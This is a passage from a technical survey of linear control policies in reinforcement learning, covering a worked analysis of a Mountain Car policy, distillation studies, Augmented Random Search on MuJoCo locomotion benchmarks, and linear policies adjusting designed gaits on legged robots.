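| Action | Position | Speed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.969 | −30.830 | 0.575 |
| coast | −0.205 | 22.592 | −0.63 |
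| right | −0.763 | 8.237 | 0.054 |

Kohler and colleagues do not give a return for this policy. The reading below is this report's own calculation from the printed coefficients and Gymnasium's equations.

Only differences between scores affect the action, so it is a mistake to read a row by itself. The large speed coefficient for coasting, for instance, suggests that a moving car mostly coasts. In fact the low constant keeps that score below the others at most speeds. Subtracting the left row from the right row gives

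−1.732 × position + 39.067 × speed − 0.521

and the car prefers right to left when this is positive, which means when

speed > 0.044 × position + 0.013

At position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the car pushes left if its velocity is below the threshold of −0.009, and otherwise pushes right unless it is moving fast enough to coast. It coasts only when its velocity is above 0.048 − 0.039 × position, which is 0.067 here, and the simulator caps speed at 0.07. The policy is therefore close to the speed rule in this part of the valley.

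The coefficient on speed is 23 times the coefficient on position, mostly because of their units. Over its full range, from −0.07 to 0.07, speed changes the difference between the two scores by 5.5, while position, which ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, changes it by 3.1. Position therefore also influences the policy's choices, noticeably when the car is on the slopes.

On the left slope the threshold is negative. At −1.0 it is −0.031, so a car still climbing leftwards at 0.03 already pushes right, which wastes some of the height it could have gained. On the right slope the threshold is positive, so a car that is climbing towards the flag too slowly pushes left and gives up the climb. Turning back early makes sense if the car cannot reach the flag on this attempt. The energy equation shows how much speed it needs:

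| Position on the right slope | Policy pushes left below this speed | Speed needed to reach the flag at full power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.031 | 0 |

As the car climbs, the speed it needs to reach the flag falls, but the speed above which the policy pushes right rises. Low on the slope, the policy keeps pushing right in climbs that will fail, and higher up it stops pushing right in climbs that would succeed. It never pushes right beyond position 0.41, but this error matters little because a car that arrives there at a speed of 0.03 reaches the flag in about three steps whatever the policy does.

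A worse problem, which appears only in the closed loop, is that the car can get stuck. At a position of −0.386, gravity pulls the car back exactly as hard as the engine can push. For a car at rest there, the scores are 0.20 for left, −0.55 for coasting and 0.35 for right, so the policy pushes right, the two forces cancel, and the car stays where it is. A car that starts at −0.4 rocks between about −0.40 and −0.37 until the 200 steps run out, never moving fast enough for the policy to switch to pushing left. By this calculation, every start between about −0.43 and −0.40 ends the same way, which is roughly one start in seven. A car that starts at −0.5 swings right, swings back to about −1.0 and then reaches the flag.

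The speed rule does not have this fault, because it pushes left as soon as the car starts to roll back. An engineer could also remove the resting point from the printed policy by raising the constant for left from 0.575 to 0.96. This moves the position where the push on a car at rest switches direction from −0.30 to the bottom of the valley. It also raises the thresholds on the right slope, which are already too high near the top, so the engineer would have to test the new policy over a full set of starts.

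The fault would be hard to find by watching a few episodes, since most starts are fine. It would also be hard to find from the coefficients without the equation of motion, because the nine numbers alone don't show that −0.386 is special.

### Measuring readability without people

Studies with human readers are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements a computer can make. They distilled published deep networks into 15 kinds of simpler policy: linear policies, decision trees of several sizes, "oblique" trees (in which each question compares a weighted sum with a threshold), and small neural networks. Repeating this across tasks and settings gave them about 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for small control tasks such as Mountain Car.

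They then rewrote each policy as plain Python with every multiplication and comparison written out, a step they call unfolding. They use the time the code takes to produce an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size of the code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. For the Mountain Car policy, one decision takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons.

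Before unfolding, policies of the same kind scored almost the same however many parameters they had, because a single call to a software library hid the computation. This contradicts an older finding that people's ratings of interpretability depend on a model's size. After unfolding, larger policies did score worse.

The two measurements sometimes rank policies differently. Trees were easier to read than neural networks when measured by run time, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No kind of policy gave the best balance of readability and return on every task. A small network did best on Lunar Lander, a task in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags, while a tree did best on one of the Atari games. On Lunar Lander, Kohler and colleagues could also simplify the policy up to a point without lowering its return.

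They also trained a statistical model to predict how readable a good policy would be from features of its task. The number of state variables was the most useful predictor of both run time (by far, with an importance of 81 out of 100) and size (36). Mountain Car has only two state variables, which favours a readable policy.

Kohler and colleagues cite user studies that favoured decision trees over linear formulas, but those studies come from work on classification, where a model sorts cases into categories and its answer does not change the next case. Their result is still plausible for Mountain Car. A tree with one question, "Is the car moving right?", is a complete policy, and a reader understands it faster than the table of nine coefficients, which behaves almost identically at the bottom of the valley. Neither run time nor code size reflects the effort of predicting where the car will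 end up, including the resting point at −0.386.

Their list of tasks also seems to swap two thresholds. It gives a return of 90 as the threshold for solving Mountain Car and −110 for the continuous version, in which the car can push with any force between −1 and 1. Every step in the ordinary version subtracts a point, so no policy can have a positive return, and *BASIL* gives −110 as its threshold. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* describes a bonus of 100 at the flag, minus 0.1 × push² at each step, with a limit of 999 steps. The lowest possible return is then −99.9, so even a policy that failed completely would pass a threshold of −110. A threshold of 90 makes sense there, as it allows 100 steps at full power. The error may be only in the printed list, but if it also got into the analysis, it affected the statistical model, which used the threshold as an input.

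### Linear copies of deep networks

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, distilled deep networks into linear policies for two control tasks. Ordinary imitation treats every mistake alike. Their method also uses the advantage of each action, which is how much more return it brings than the expert's average choice in the same state. The linear policy is trained to raise

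expected advantage − η × (squared difference from the expert's action probabilities)

where η sets the weight on imitation. The first term concentrates the copy's limited flexibility on the decisions that affect the return. The method needs only a fixed set of recorded episodes, whereas Kohler and colleagues got their best copies by repeatedly asking the expert what it would do in states the copy had reached.

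The first task is a modified Inverted Pendulum, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, much as in CartPole. Dispoto and colleagues replaced the continuous force with 100 numbered actions, spread over angles a from 0 to 4π, and applied a force of 3 × sin(a). The sine passes through two full cycles, so most forces appear about four times under different numbers. This makes plain imitation harder, because a copy counts as wrong if it picks a different number with the same force. The advantage term scores the two actions equally. Adding it raised the linear policy's average return and made the results vary less between training runs.

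A linear policy can handle this odd set of actions. About 25 neighbouring actions, with angles from 3π/2 to 5π/2, cover the forces from −3 to 3 in increasing order. If the coefficients also increase steadily from each action to the next, and the constants are set to match, the policy picks a higher force as one weighted sum of the measurements grows. It then acts as an ordinary linear balancing rule, with the force rounded to about 25 levels.

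The second task is the continuous version of Mountain Car, with the force divided into 50 levels. The linear policy came close to the network's return through imitation alone. Dispoto and colleagues explain that small errors do little harm in this task but build up quickly in the pole-balancing task. With two measurements and 50 actions, the policy has 100 coefficients, not counting constants, compared with six in the three-action version.

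Dispoto and colleagues plot the coefficients by action to interpret them. The leftmost pushes have large coefficients on position, which they associate with backing up to build momentum, and they suggest that the last action is likely the push to the right that follows. In the policy that Kohler and colleagues print, the left push also has the largest coefficient on position, so the car turns back more readily the further right it is. The size of one row's coefficients cannot show whether the 50-action policy also mistakenly turns back near the flag, because that depends on the differences between its rows.

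The coefficients were more informative in a third experiment, on simulated financial trading. The expert was a set of boosted decision trees, and a standard ranking of its inputs marked most of them as important. In the linear copy, two inputs stood out, with coefficients of similar size and opposite sign. Together they form a rule to buy when the volume of offers to buy at the best price exceeds that of offers to sell, and to bet on a price fall when it is smaller. The rule is profitable only if trading is free, as it was in the simulation. Dispoto and colleagues acknowledge that linear models may be too limited for more complex tasks.

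Copying a deep network more closely can take many more rules. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) imitates a network for the continuous Mountain Car with 32 linear pieces, each covering its own region of positions and speeds. The pieces follow the network's pattern of forces, which the penalty for pushing hard helped shape. But a single rule is enough to get the car out of the valley. The energy argument also holds for the continuous version, so a rule that multiplies the speed by a large coefficient, clipped to the engine's limits, keeps adding energy until the car reaches the flag. It fails only if the car starts at rest at the exact bottom of the valley, because the rule then applies no force and the car never moves.

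## Simulated walking and running: linear policies against deep networks

Mountain Car has two measurements and one engine. A walking robot has many sensors and several motors, and until 2017 researchers mostly used deep networks to control simulated ones. Their standard test was a set of locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, which the company OpenAI packaged in its Gym library. In each task, a simulated body has to travel forward as fast as it can for up to 1,000 time steps. The size of a linear policy (leaving out constants) varies a great deal from task to task:

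| Task | Body | Inputs | Motors | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | three-link snake in a fluid | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Hopper | single leg | 11 | 3 | 33 |
| HalfCheetah | flat two-legged runner | 17 | 6 | 102 |
| Walker2d | flat two-legged walker | 17 | 6 | 102 |
| Ant | four legs | 111 | 8 | 888 |
| Humanoid | two legs and two arms | 376 | 17 | 6,392 |

The reward at each step is mostly forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also give a bonus at each step for not having fallen.

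### Why the tasks seemed to need deep networks

All six bodies have fewer motors than degrees of freedom, because no motor acts directly on the torso. In the legged tasks, the forces also change abruptly whenever a foot hits or leaves the ground, so no single linear model describes a whole stride. The theory under which a linear rule is optimal for the pole therefore doesn't apply.

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* that the algorithms that had recently solved these tasks all used multi-layer networks. They took this as a sign of a widespread belief that movements like running need a very flexible policy. Nobody had carefully compared the networks with anything simpler.

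A linear policy has no clock or memory, so the rhythm of its steps comes from the closed loop between the policy and the body. As a leg swings forward, the joint readings change, and the new readings eventually reverse the torque. In the pole example, a slightly negative k₂ would make each swing larger than the last. In a legged robot, motor limits and contact with the ground can stop this growth, and the body can settle into a repeating motion called a limit cycle.

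### Linear policies trained by policy gradient

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained linear policies with the natural policy gradient. During training, the agent draws each action at random from a bell curve centred on Kx + b, and the method raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It limits how much each update can change the action probabilities, rather than how much it can change the coefficients.

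They also trained a slightly more flexible policy, which applies a linear rule to several hundred computed features of the form

yᵢ = sin(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ/ν + φᵢ)

The numbers Pᵢⱼ and φᵢ are random and fixed, and ν is roughly the typical distance between two observations. Rajeswaran and colleagues call this the RBF policy, after the radial basis functions that such features approximate. The policy is linear in its features, but a person can't picture the sine of a random mixture of joint angles. They note that it amounts to a two-layer network whose first layer is never trained.

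These are the final returns without random noise in the actions, next to published scores for deep networks trained with TRPO. TRPO is another policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

| Task | Linear | RBF | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
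| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policies scored within 1% of the networks on Hopper and Humanoid, and 6% to 14% lower on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. Each task had only three training runs, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The linear policies also trained almost 20 times faster, because they have far fewer parameters to adjust.

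Swimmer is the only task where the linear policy clearly won, and the network did worse there because of how it was trained. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) changed the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, to 0.9999, so that rewards far in the future counted almost fully. Networks trained with PPO at this setting averaged 334.

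### Policies that fall over when pushed

Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their policies worked only close to the motion they were trained on. The standard tasks start every episode from nearly the same position, and most end it when the body falls. A walker that started upright could walk very well, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. A swimmer could not turn back after its heading changed.

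The return gives training no reason to choose good coefficients for states that never come up, and this is true of a network as well. The remedy was therefore to change the tasks. In the new versions, some episodes started with the walker lying on the ground, and the swimmer and ant started out facing random directions. Falling no longer ended the episode. The reward for the hopper and walker became

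speed − 3 × (error in torso height)² − 0.1 × (effort)²

so that getting up paid off even before the body moved forward. Rajeswaran and colleagues also made some bodies heavier or their motors weaker, because a strong enough motor makes most of these tasks easy.

On the new walker task, an RBF policy with 500 random features had the highest return, followed by a fully connected network. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently. Rajeswaran and colleagues also pushed the walker and hopper for half a second, something they had never done during training. Policies trained from varied starting states withstood the pushes best, and the RBF policy was more robust than the linear one.

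A linear policy has to use the same coefficients for getting up and for walking, which may explain its clumsier walk, but the experiment doesn't rule out slow learning as the cause. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the linear policies as "not exemplary" on these wider tasks, but "not terrible either".

### Augmented Random Search

Around the same time, *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) showed that a form of random search could train neural networks for MuJoCo tasks. It matched TRPO's performance with at most ten times as much data. Mania and colleagues combined the two results by using random search to train linear policies. They also removed several components of the earlier search, such as converting returns into ranks. They called their method Augmented Random Search (ARS), and it works as follows:

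1. Start with a table of coefficients M in which every entry is zero.
2. Draw N random tables δ₁, …, δ_N of the same shape, with each entry from a standard normal distribution. Each table is a direction in which M could move.
3. For each direction, run one episode with M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and record the two returns, r₊ and r₋.
4. Rank the directions by the better of their two returns and keep the best b.
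5. Move M along the directions that are left, by an amount that depends on the difference in returns:

   M ← M + (α/(bσ)) × Σ(r₊ − r₋)δ

Here α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the 2b returns.
6. Update the running average and standard deviation that the policy uses to rescale each input, and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose a policy has two coefficients, both zero, and ν = 0.03, α = 0.02, N = 3 and b = 2. The first direction is (1, 0.5), with returns of 120 forwards and 80 backwards. The second is (−0.5, 1), with returns of 80 forwards and 120 backwards. The third has returns of 60 and 50, so the search drops it. The four remaining returns have a standard deviation of 20, and the sum in step 5 is 40 × (1, 0.5) − 40 × (−0.5, 1) = (60, −20). Multiplying by 0.02/(2 × 20) gives the new coefficients, (0.03, −0.01).

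The method doesn't compute derivatives or use individual rewards. It also adds no noise to the actions, so every episode tests a fixed linear policy.

Dividing by σ keeps the steps from growing too large. Once the humanoid can run, a small change in its coefficients can make it fall early, so returns vary far more than they did at the start. Without the division, according to Mania and colleagues, the steps at iteration 300 would be a thousand times larger than the first ones. Dropping the worst directions helps because, when a direction gives low returns both ways, moving either way along it is unlikely to improve the policy.

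The next table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to reach a given return. Basic search already includes the division by σ.

| Task | Target return | Basic search | With rescaled inputs | With best directions too | Linear, natural gradient | Network, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 427 | 427 | 1,450 | never |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 89,493 | 3,013 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
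| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 10,240 | 2,720 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 392,000 | 89,600 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 101,066 | 60,533 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | never | 142,600 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

All three versions search essentially the same set of linear policies, but the full version needed 45 times fewer episodes than basic search on Hopper and 16 times fewer on Walker2d.

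The comparison between methods is less reliable than it looks. Mania and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest episode counts on three random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices), and those counts leave out the episodes used to find the settings. They criticise this practice themselves. On a simple enough problem with a fixed seed, a researcher could tune the step size until the method succeeds in a single step, but this would not show that new problems of that kind need only one step.

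### What the search found

The best linear policies had average returns of 365 on Swimmer, 3,909 on Hopper, 6,722 on HalfCheetah, 11,389 on Walker2d, 5,146 on Ant and 11,600 on Humanoid. Mania and colleagues averaged each policy's return over 100 episodes, so a lucky episode can't explain the figures. But they took the best result over every setting and all three seeds, so the figures show how well a linear policy can do, and a typical training run achieves less.

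On Walker2d and Humanoid, these returns are about twice those that Rajeswaran and colleagues got from linear policies. The natural policy gradient had therefore missed much better coefficients. The earlier returns had seemed a fair estimate of what a linear policy could do because they nearly matched those of the networks.

To measure reliability, Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 random seeds per task. About 70% of the runs succeeded on every task except Walker2d, where only 20% did. Some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more time, and others had settled on a poor way of moving. Such a large test was practical because the method needs little computation. On Humanoid, the median run reached a return of 6,000 in 21 minutes on 48 processors. That is about 16 hours of processor time, compared with 240 hours for the earlier evolution strategies.

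In *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks*, Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024) trained linear policies with evolution strategies and outperformed ARS on most of their benchmarks. Some of ARS's failures may therefore be due more to its search method than to the task.

Linear policies fell furthest behind deep networks on HalfCheetah. After 10 million time steps, ARS averaged 5,024, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep method that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, had reached about 11,500. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus and only a small penalty for effort, so the return divided by 1,000 is roughly the average speed in metres per second. The linear policy ran at about 5 metres per second and the network at more than 11. The gaps were smaller on the other tasks in the comparison. ARS was ahead of SAC on Hopper (3,306 to about 3,000)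 and Walker2d (4,205 to about 3,500) and behind on Ant (2,072 to about 2,500).

The HalfCheetah result alone can't show whether a linear policy is too simple to run that fast. No ARS run averaged more than 6,722, but the search might have missed better coefficients, as the natural policy gradient did on Walker2d. Wabartha and Pineau address the question by controlling a similar cheetah with a policy made of several linear pieces.

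### What a high return measures

Humanoid gives a survival bonus of 5 points per step, so a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps collects 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort. That is close to the target of 5,280 that Rajeswaran and colleagues set. Assuming every episode ran to its full length, their linear policy earned about 1,440 points beyond the survival bonus, their network about 1,480, and the best ARS policy about 6,600.

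The bonus also interferes with training. Any change that makes the humanoid fall early loses thousands of points, so a search that starts with a standing body tends to avoid steps that risk a fall. At first, ARS found policies that stood still for the whole episode. Mania and colleagues solved this by subtracting the bonus during training and restoring it for the final scores, so the success of ARS depended partly on people noticing the problem and changing the reward. They suggest that the bonus was meant for policies with random actions, which keep the body moving anyway.

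Even some successful policies had strange gaits, with humanoids hopping on one leg, walking backwards or moving in a swirl. Mania and colleagues cite this variety as evidence that linear policies are expressive enough for the tasks. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht concludes that the tasks are considerably easier than people had believed, and that they seem to reward "taking advantage of simulation approximations in MuJoCo" more than reasonable ways of walking.

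The Walker2d scores support him. At each step, the walker gets one point for staying up and one point per metre per second of forward speed, minus a small penalty. To score 11,389 in 1,000 steps, it has to average more than 10 metres per second from a standing start. That is about the average speed of the men's 100-metre world record, and the walker is only about 1.5 metres tall.

Raffin and colleagues went further and removed the observations from the learned policy. Their policy moves each joint back and forth along a sine wave, and random search chooses the wave's amplitude, offset and timing. The frequency can differ between the two halves of each swing. Because the policy doesn't use the state, it can compute the whole sequence of target positions before the episode starts. For Swimmer, their published version swings both joints at 0.62 cycles per second, with the second joint one-twentieth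 of a cycle behind the first.

They compared these oscillators with ARS and SAC, giving each method a million time steps and repeating every experiment ten times:

| Task | Oscillators | ARS | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 240 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 4,039 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 10,538 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 444 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 4,514 |

The oscillators matched or beat the linear policies on every task except Hopper. A million steps is early in training for ARS, especially on Walker2d, and its best policies score far higher. But a HalfCheetah return of 2,000 or an Ant return of 1,200 is not evidence that a policy responds sensibly to what it observes.

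The oscillators do get some help from feedback. A separate controller turns each target position into a torque:

torque = k_p × (target − joint angle) − k_d × joint speed

Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the robot, but it can also be seen as a policy that is linear in the joint's angle and speed, with an offset that changes over time. The oscillator supplies the rhythm that an ARS policy has to produce through feedback.

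They also tested whether high returns in simulation carry over to a real robot. In a different simulator, a network trained with SAC drove a cat-sized four-legged robot at 0.81 metres per second, and the oscillators drove it at 0.55. On the real robot, the network reached only 0.04 metres per second because it sent rapid, jerky commands that the motors couldn't follow well, while the oscillators reached 0.36. The experiment didn't include a linear policy, but it shows that a policy's speed in simulation can be a poor guide to its speed on a real robot.

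### When the search misses policies that exist

Good linear policies exist for Ant and Humanoid, but a different training method can fail to find them. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search*, Shin and Kim (2020) used ARS to train linear policies to imitate an expert instead of maximising the task's reward. They trained a network called the discriminator to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the linear policy's, and rewarded the policy for behaviour that the discriminator classified as the expert's.

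The linear policies got about the same return as the expert on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. The Walker2d result is weak evidence, because the expert averaged only 1,021. A walker that stood still for a whole episode would get nearly as much from the bonus of one point per step.

Shin and Kim's method learned very slowly on Ant and Humanoid. Their introduction claims that linear policies can achieve high rewards on all the tasks, but their conclusion concedes that the method was not competitive on these two "within reasonable training time". Two years earlier, Mania and colleagues had found linear policies with returns of 5,146 on Ant and 11,600 on Humanoid, using an earlier version of these tasks. The limits of what a linear policy can represent therefore can't explain why Shin and Kim found none with a high return.

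The changing reward is one likely cause. The discriminator keeps learning throughout training, so the same behaviour can earn different rewards at different times, and ARS relies entirely on comparing rewards. Imitation may also be a harder goal than speed, because the discriminator gives higher rewards for gaits closer to the expert's, which a linear policy might not be able to reproduce.

### Newer scores and harder tasks

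The deep-network returns in these comparisons date from 2017 to 2023, and newer methods may well score higher. Researchers still use the tasks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) includes Ant and HalfCheetah, but it reports rescaled scores that can't be compared with raw returns.

*LocoMuJoCo* (2026) is a more demanding benchmark that tests whole-body control, including the imitation of recorded movement, as well as speed in a straight line. Its core algorithms train neural networks. Running forward from a standard starting position does not show that a policy can follow a set sequence of movements, let alone handle objects with a robot hand, so the returns on Ant and Humanoid do not establish whether a fixed linear policy could do either.

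*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) applies linear rules to motion imitation, in which a simulated character has to follow a reference movement. A deep network represents a policy whose linear rule changes over time. The action Jacobian is the table of how much each action changes per unit of each input, which for a linear policy is K. Training penalises large entries in this table to make the movement smoother. To understand the character's behaviour, someone would have to read a sequence of these tables, or the network that represents them.

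### Reading 6,392 coefficients

Hopper's 33 coefficients fit on an index card. Computing one action by hand takes 33 multiplications and 30 additions, or about ten minutes at ten seconds per operation. For Humanoid, one action takes 6,392 multiplications and 6,375 additions, or about 35 hours of work for 15 milliseconds of movement. A Humanoid network with two hidden layers of 256 units, a common size for these tasks, would have about 167,000 parameters. The linear policy is 26 times smaller but still too large to work through by hand in practice.

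At least 28 of the humanoid's 376 inputs are always zero, because they describe the fixed ground or forces from motors that the body doesn't have. The 476 coefficients on these inputs therefore have no effect. Random search doesn't remove them or tend to set other unimportant coefficients to zero, because each update adds a random number to every coefficient.

Many of the remaining inputs overlap. Only 45 describe the position and speed of the torso and joints. Another 224 describe the inertia and velocity of each body part, which the simulator calculates from those 45 with nonlinear formulas. If two rescaled inputs always rise and fall together, adding 5 to the coefficient on one and subtracting 5 from the other doesn't change the humanoid's behaviour. A large coefficient on the speed of the left shin therefore doesn't show that the policy depends on the left shin, because coefficients on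 other inputs may cancel its effect.

These computed inputs also weaken the claim that a linear rule can control a humanoid. A policy linear in the 45 basic readings would have 765 coefficients and be easier to read, but it might not make the humanoid run as well.

An engineer could still learn from experiments, such as setting all the linear policy's coefficients on contact forces to zero and checking whether the humanoid still runs. But the same test works on a network if the engineer replaces its contact-force inputs with constants.

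Even from Hopper's short table, a reader can't tell whether the hopper will stay up. For the pole, two coefficients and a quadratic equation were enough to determine stability. For a repeating motion such as hopping, engineers follow a small disturbance through one full cycle, including the moments when the foot lands and leaves the ground, and check whether it has shrunk. Almost all the difficulty comes from the body and its contact with the ground, so the calculation is nearly as hard for a linear policy as for a network.

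## Legged robots: linear policies on top of a designed gait

A linear policy for the simulated humanoid needs 6,392 coefficients, and it has to both produce the rhythm of the steps and keep the body upright. Engineers who use linear policies on physical robots usually separate these tasks. A hand-written program called a trajectory generator moves each foot around a repeating path, and the linear policy only adjusts that path as the robot tilts or the ground slopes. The policy then needs at most a few hundred coefficients, and in one case 13.

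### How the generator and the policy fit together

Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains*, use one of the simplest generators. Their robot, Stoch 2, has four legs, costs less than $3,000 and trots, moving diagonally opposite legs together. Each foot follows half an ellipse. If s runs from 0 to 1 while the foot is in the air, its position relative to the hip, in metres, is

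forward = −(l/2) × cos(πs)

height = −0.243 + 0.06 × sin(πs)

where l is the step length. With l = 0.1, the foot leaves the ground 5 cm behind the hip, rises 6 cm and lands 5 cm in front. It then moves straight back along the ground, which pushes the body forward. The cycle takes 0.4 seconds. A fixed calculation called inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that put the foot in the right place, and the motors track those angles.

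The linear policy has five outputs for each leg: the step length, the angle by which the path turns left or right, and three shifts that move the whole path forwards, sideways or up. Its 11 inputs are the body's sideways tilt, forward tilt and heading at the last three time steps, plus the slope of the ground in two directions, which the robot estimates from the positions of its feet. With four legs, the policy has 20 outputs and so 20 × 11 = 220 coefficients.

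Geometry explains why a linear rule can handle slopes. Suppose the body is parallel to the ground, with its hips 24.3 cm above it. To put a foot vertically below its hip, the policy has to shift the foot's path downhill by 24.3 × tan(slope) centimetres, which is 2.1 cm at 5 degrees and 4.7 cm at 11. Over this range the tangent is within about 1% of a straight line, so a single coefficient of 0.42 cm per degree is enough. The learned policy similarly moves the front foot further back as the climb gets steeper. Paigwar and colleagues built this strategy in before training, by fitting the starting coefficients to hand-tuned settings based on it.

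Paigwar and colleagues trained the policy with ARS in 72 rounds of 440 short episodes. In simulation, the robot trotted over slopes of up to 11 degrees and adjusted its steps within half a second of a sideways push of 100 newtons. They left hardware tests for future work and did not train a neural network for comparison.

### The same idea on a real robot

*Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators* (Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) introduced the general design and used it on Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. The policy has 77 coefficients, which map seven inputs to 11 outputs. The inputs are two tilt angles, their rates of change, the commanded walking speed, and the sine and cosine of the generator's phase (its position in the step cycle). Three outputs set the frequency, stride and walking height, and each of the other eight adds a correction to one motor's target.

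A policy without memory can use the phase to keep time. Iscen and colleagues illustrate this with a point that must trace a distorted figure-eight. Where the curve crosses itself, the point must leave in a different direction on each pass, but its position alone does not show which pass it is on. A network that received only the position failed. Adding time as an input helped, and adding a generator of figure-eights brought the network close to a perfect score.

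With the gait generator, both the linear policy and a two-layer network learned to make the simulated Minitaur follow a commanded speed that rose to 0.4 metres per second and fell back to zero. ARS found good linear policies in fewer than 1,000 episodes. Without the generator, both policies learned to walk but could not keep up with the changes in speed. The generator alone did not move the robot forward. On this task, adding the generator mattered more than choosing between a linear policy and a network.

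All the slow-walking policies that Iscen and colleagues tried on the real Minitaur worked. Policies trained for speeds of up to 0.8 metres per second mostly completed their runs, although the legs sometimes slipped.

### Rough ground and foot sensors

In *Dynamics and Domain Randomized Gait Modulation with Bezier Curves*, Rahme, Abraham and colleagues (2020) tested the design on uneven ground with a low-cost quadruped. They trained a linear policy with ARS in simulation, over random bumps of up to 8 cm, or 40% of the robot's height. The policy's 12 inputs are tilt, rotation, acceleration and the phase of each foot. Its 14 outputs are a three-dimensional correction for each foot, the height of the step and how far the foot's path reaches below ground level. On rough ground, the robot walked significantly farther with this policy than with a hand-tuned gait or a policy trained only on flat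 ground. The experiments did not include a neural network.

Nothing in those 12 inputs directly measures the ground. Mhaske, Mandhare and colleagues (2025), in *Ground contact and reaction force sensing for linear policy control*, added foot sensors to the same design in simulation. One version of the policy received the force on each foot in three directions, and another received a 1 or a 0 for whether each foot was touching the ground:

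| Inputs | Coefficients | Crossed an 8-degree slope | Walked over 90 m on bumps | Fell on bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body motion only | 168 | 24 of 50 | 348 of 1,000 | 628 of 1,000 |
| With foot forces | 336 | 30 of 50 | 410 of 1,000 | 401 of 1,000 |
| With foot contacts | 224 | 50 of 50 | 490 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 |

The contact signal is 1 whenever the force exceeds a small threshold, so it contains no information that the force readings lack. The policy that used it still did better on the slope than the one that used forces. This may be because a linear policy cannot compute a threshold from a force, which the designer did beforehand, or because the version with forces has 50% more coefficients, which makes the search harder. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. The gain over body motion alone is also uncertain, because that policy's reward fell during training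 and better training might have improved its results. Mhaske and colleagues have built a working contact sensor for one foot but have not yet run the policies on a robot.

### Walking on two legs

A biped falls more easily than a quadruped. *Learning Linear Policies for Robust Bipedal Locomotion on Terrains with Varying Slopes* (2021) uses ARS to train linear policies for two bipeds, Rabbit and Digit. Rabbit's policy has 9 coefficients, and the policy for Digit, a 48-kilogram robot from Agility Robotics, has 80. In simulation the robots walked on slopes of up to 20 degrees, but the hardware tests were preliminary.

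The strongest hardware results are in a follow-up paper, *Linear Policies are Sufficient to Realize Robust Bipedal Walking on Challenging Terrains* (Krishna, Castillo and colleagues, 2022). Their policy for Digit has 12 inputs (tilt, heading error, rotation, slope, speed errors and commanded speed) and five outputs, which shape the path of whichever foot is in the air. Of the 60 possible coefficients, Krishna and colleagues fixed 47 at zero and used ARS to set the other 13.

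They did this because the earlier, unrestricted training had linked quantities that should be unrelated. For example, forward tilt affected the sideways shift of the foot, which cannot correct forward tilt. The coefficients for these links made little difference in simulation, but they made the policy fail on the real robot. Krishna and colleagues suspect that training had fitted them to details of the simulator. Since each coefficient connects one named measurement to one named feature of the step, an engineer could tell which ones made no physical sense and remove them.

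Without further tuning, the real Digit walked up slopes of 5 to 11 degrees, over steps of 4 to 8 cm and along outdoor paths, and it recovered from pushes. Krishna and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations and do not give success rates.

They also compared their policy in simulation with a compact neural network from *Robust Feedback Motion Policy Design Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The linear policy performed consistently on slopes from −25 to 25 degrees and used less energy per unit of distance. The network failed on downhill slopes and took very small steps uphill. But the two control systems also differed, because the network's controller plans joint movements while the linear policy's plans foot positions. The real Digit robot had already walked on mulch and irregular rubber using the network, which hadn't been trained on either surface.

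ARS trained all the linear policies in this table:

| Work | Robot | Inputs | Outputs | Coefficients | Ground | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
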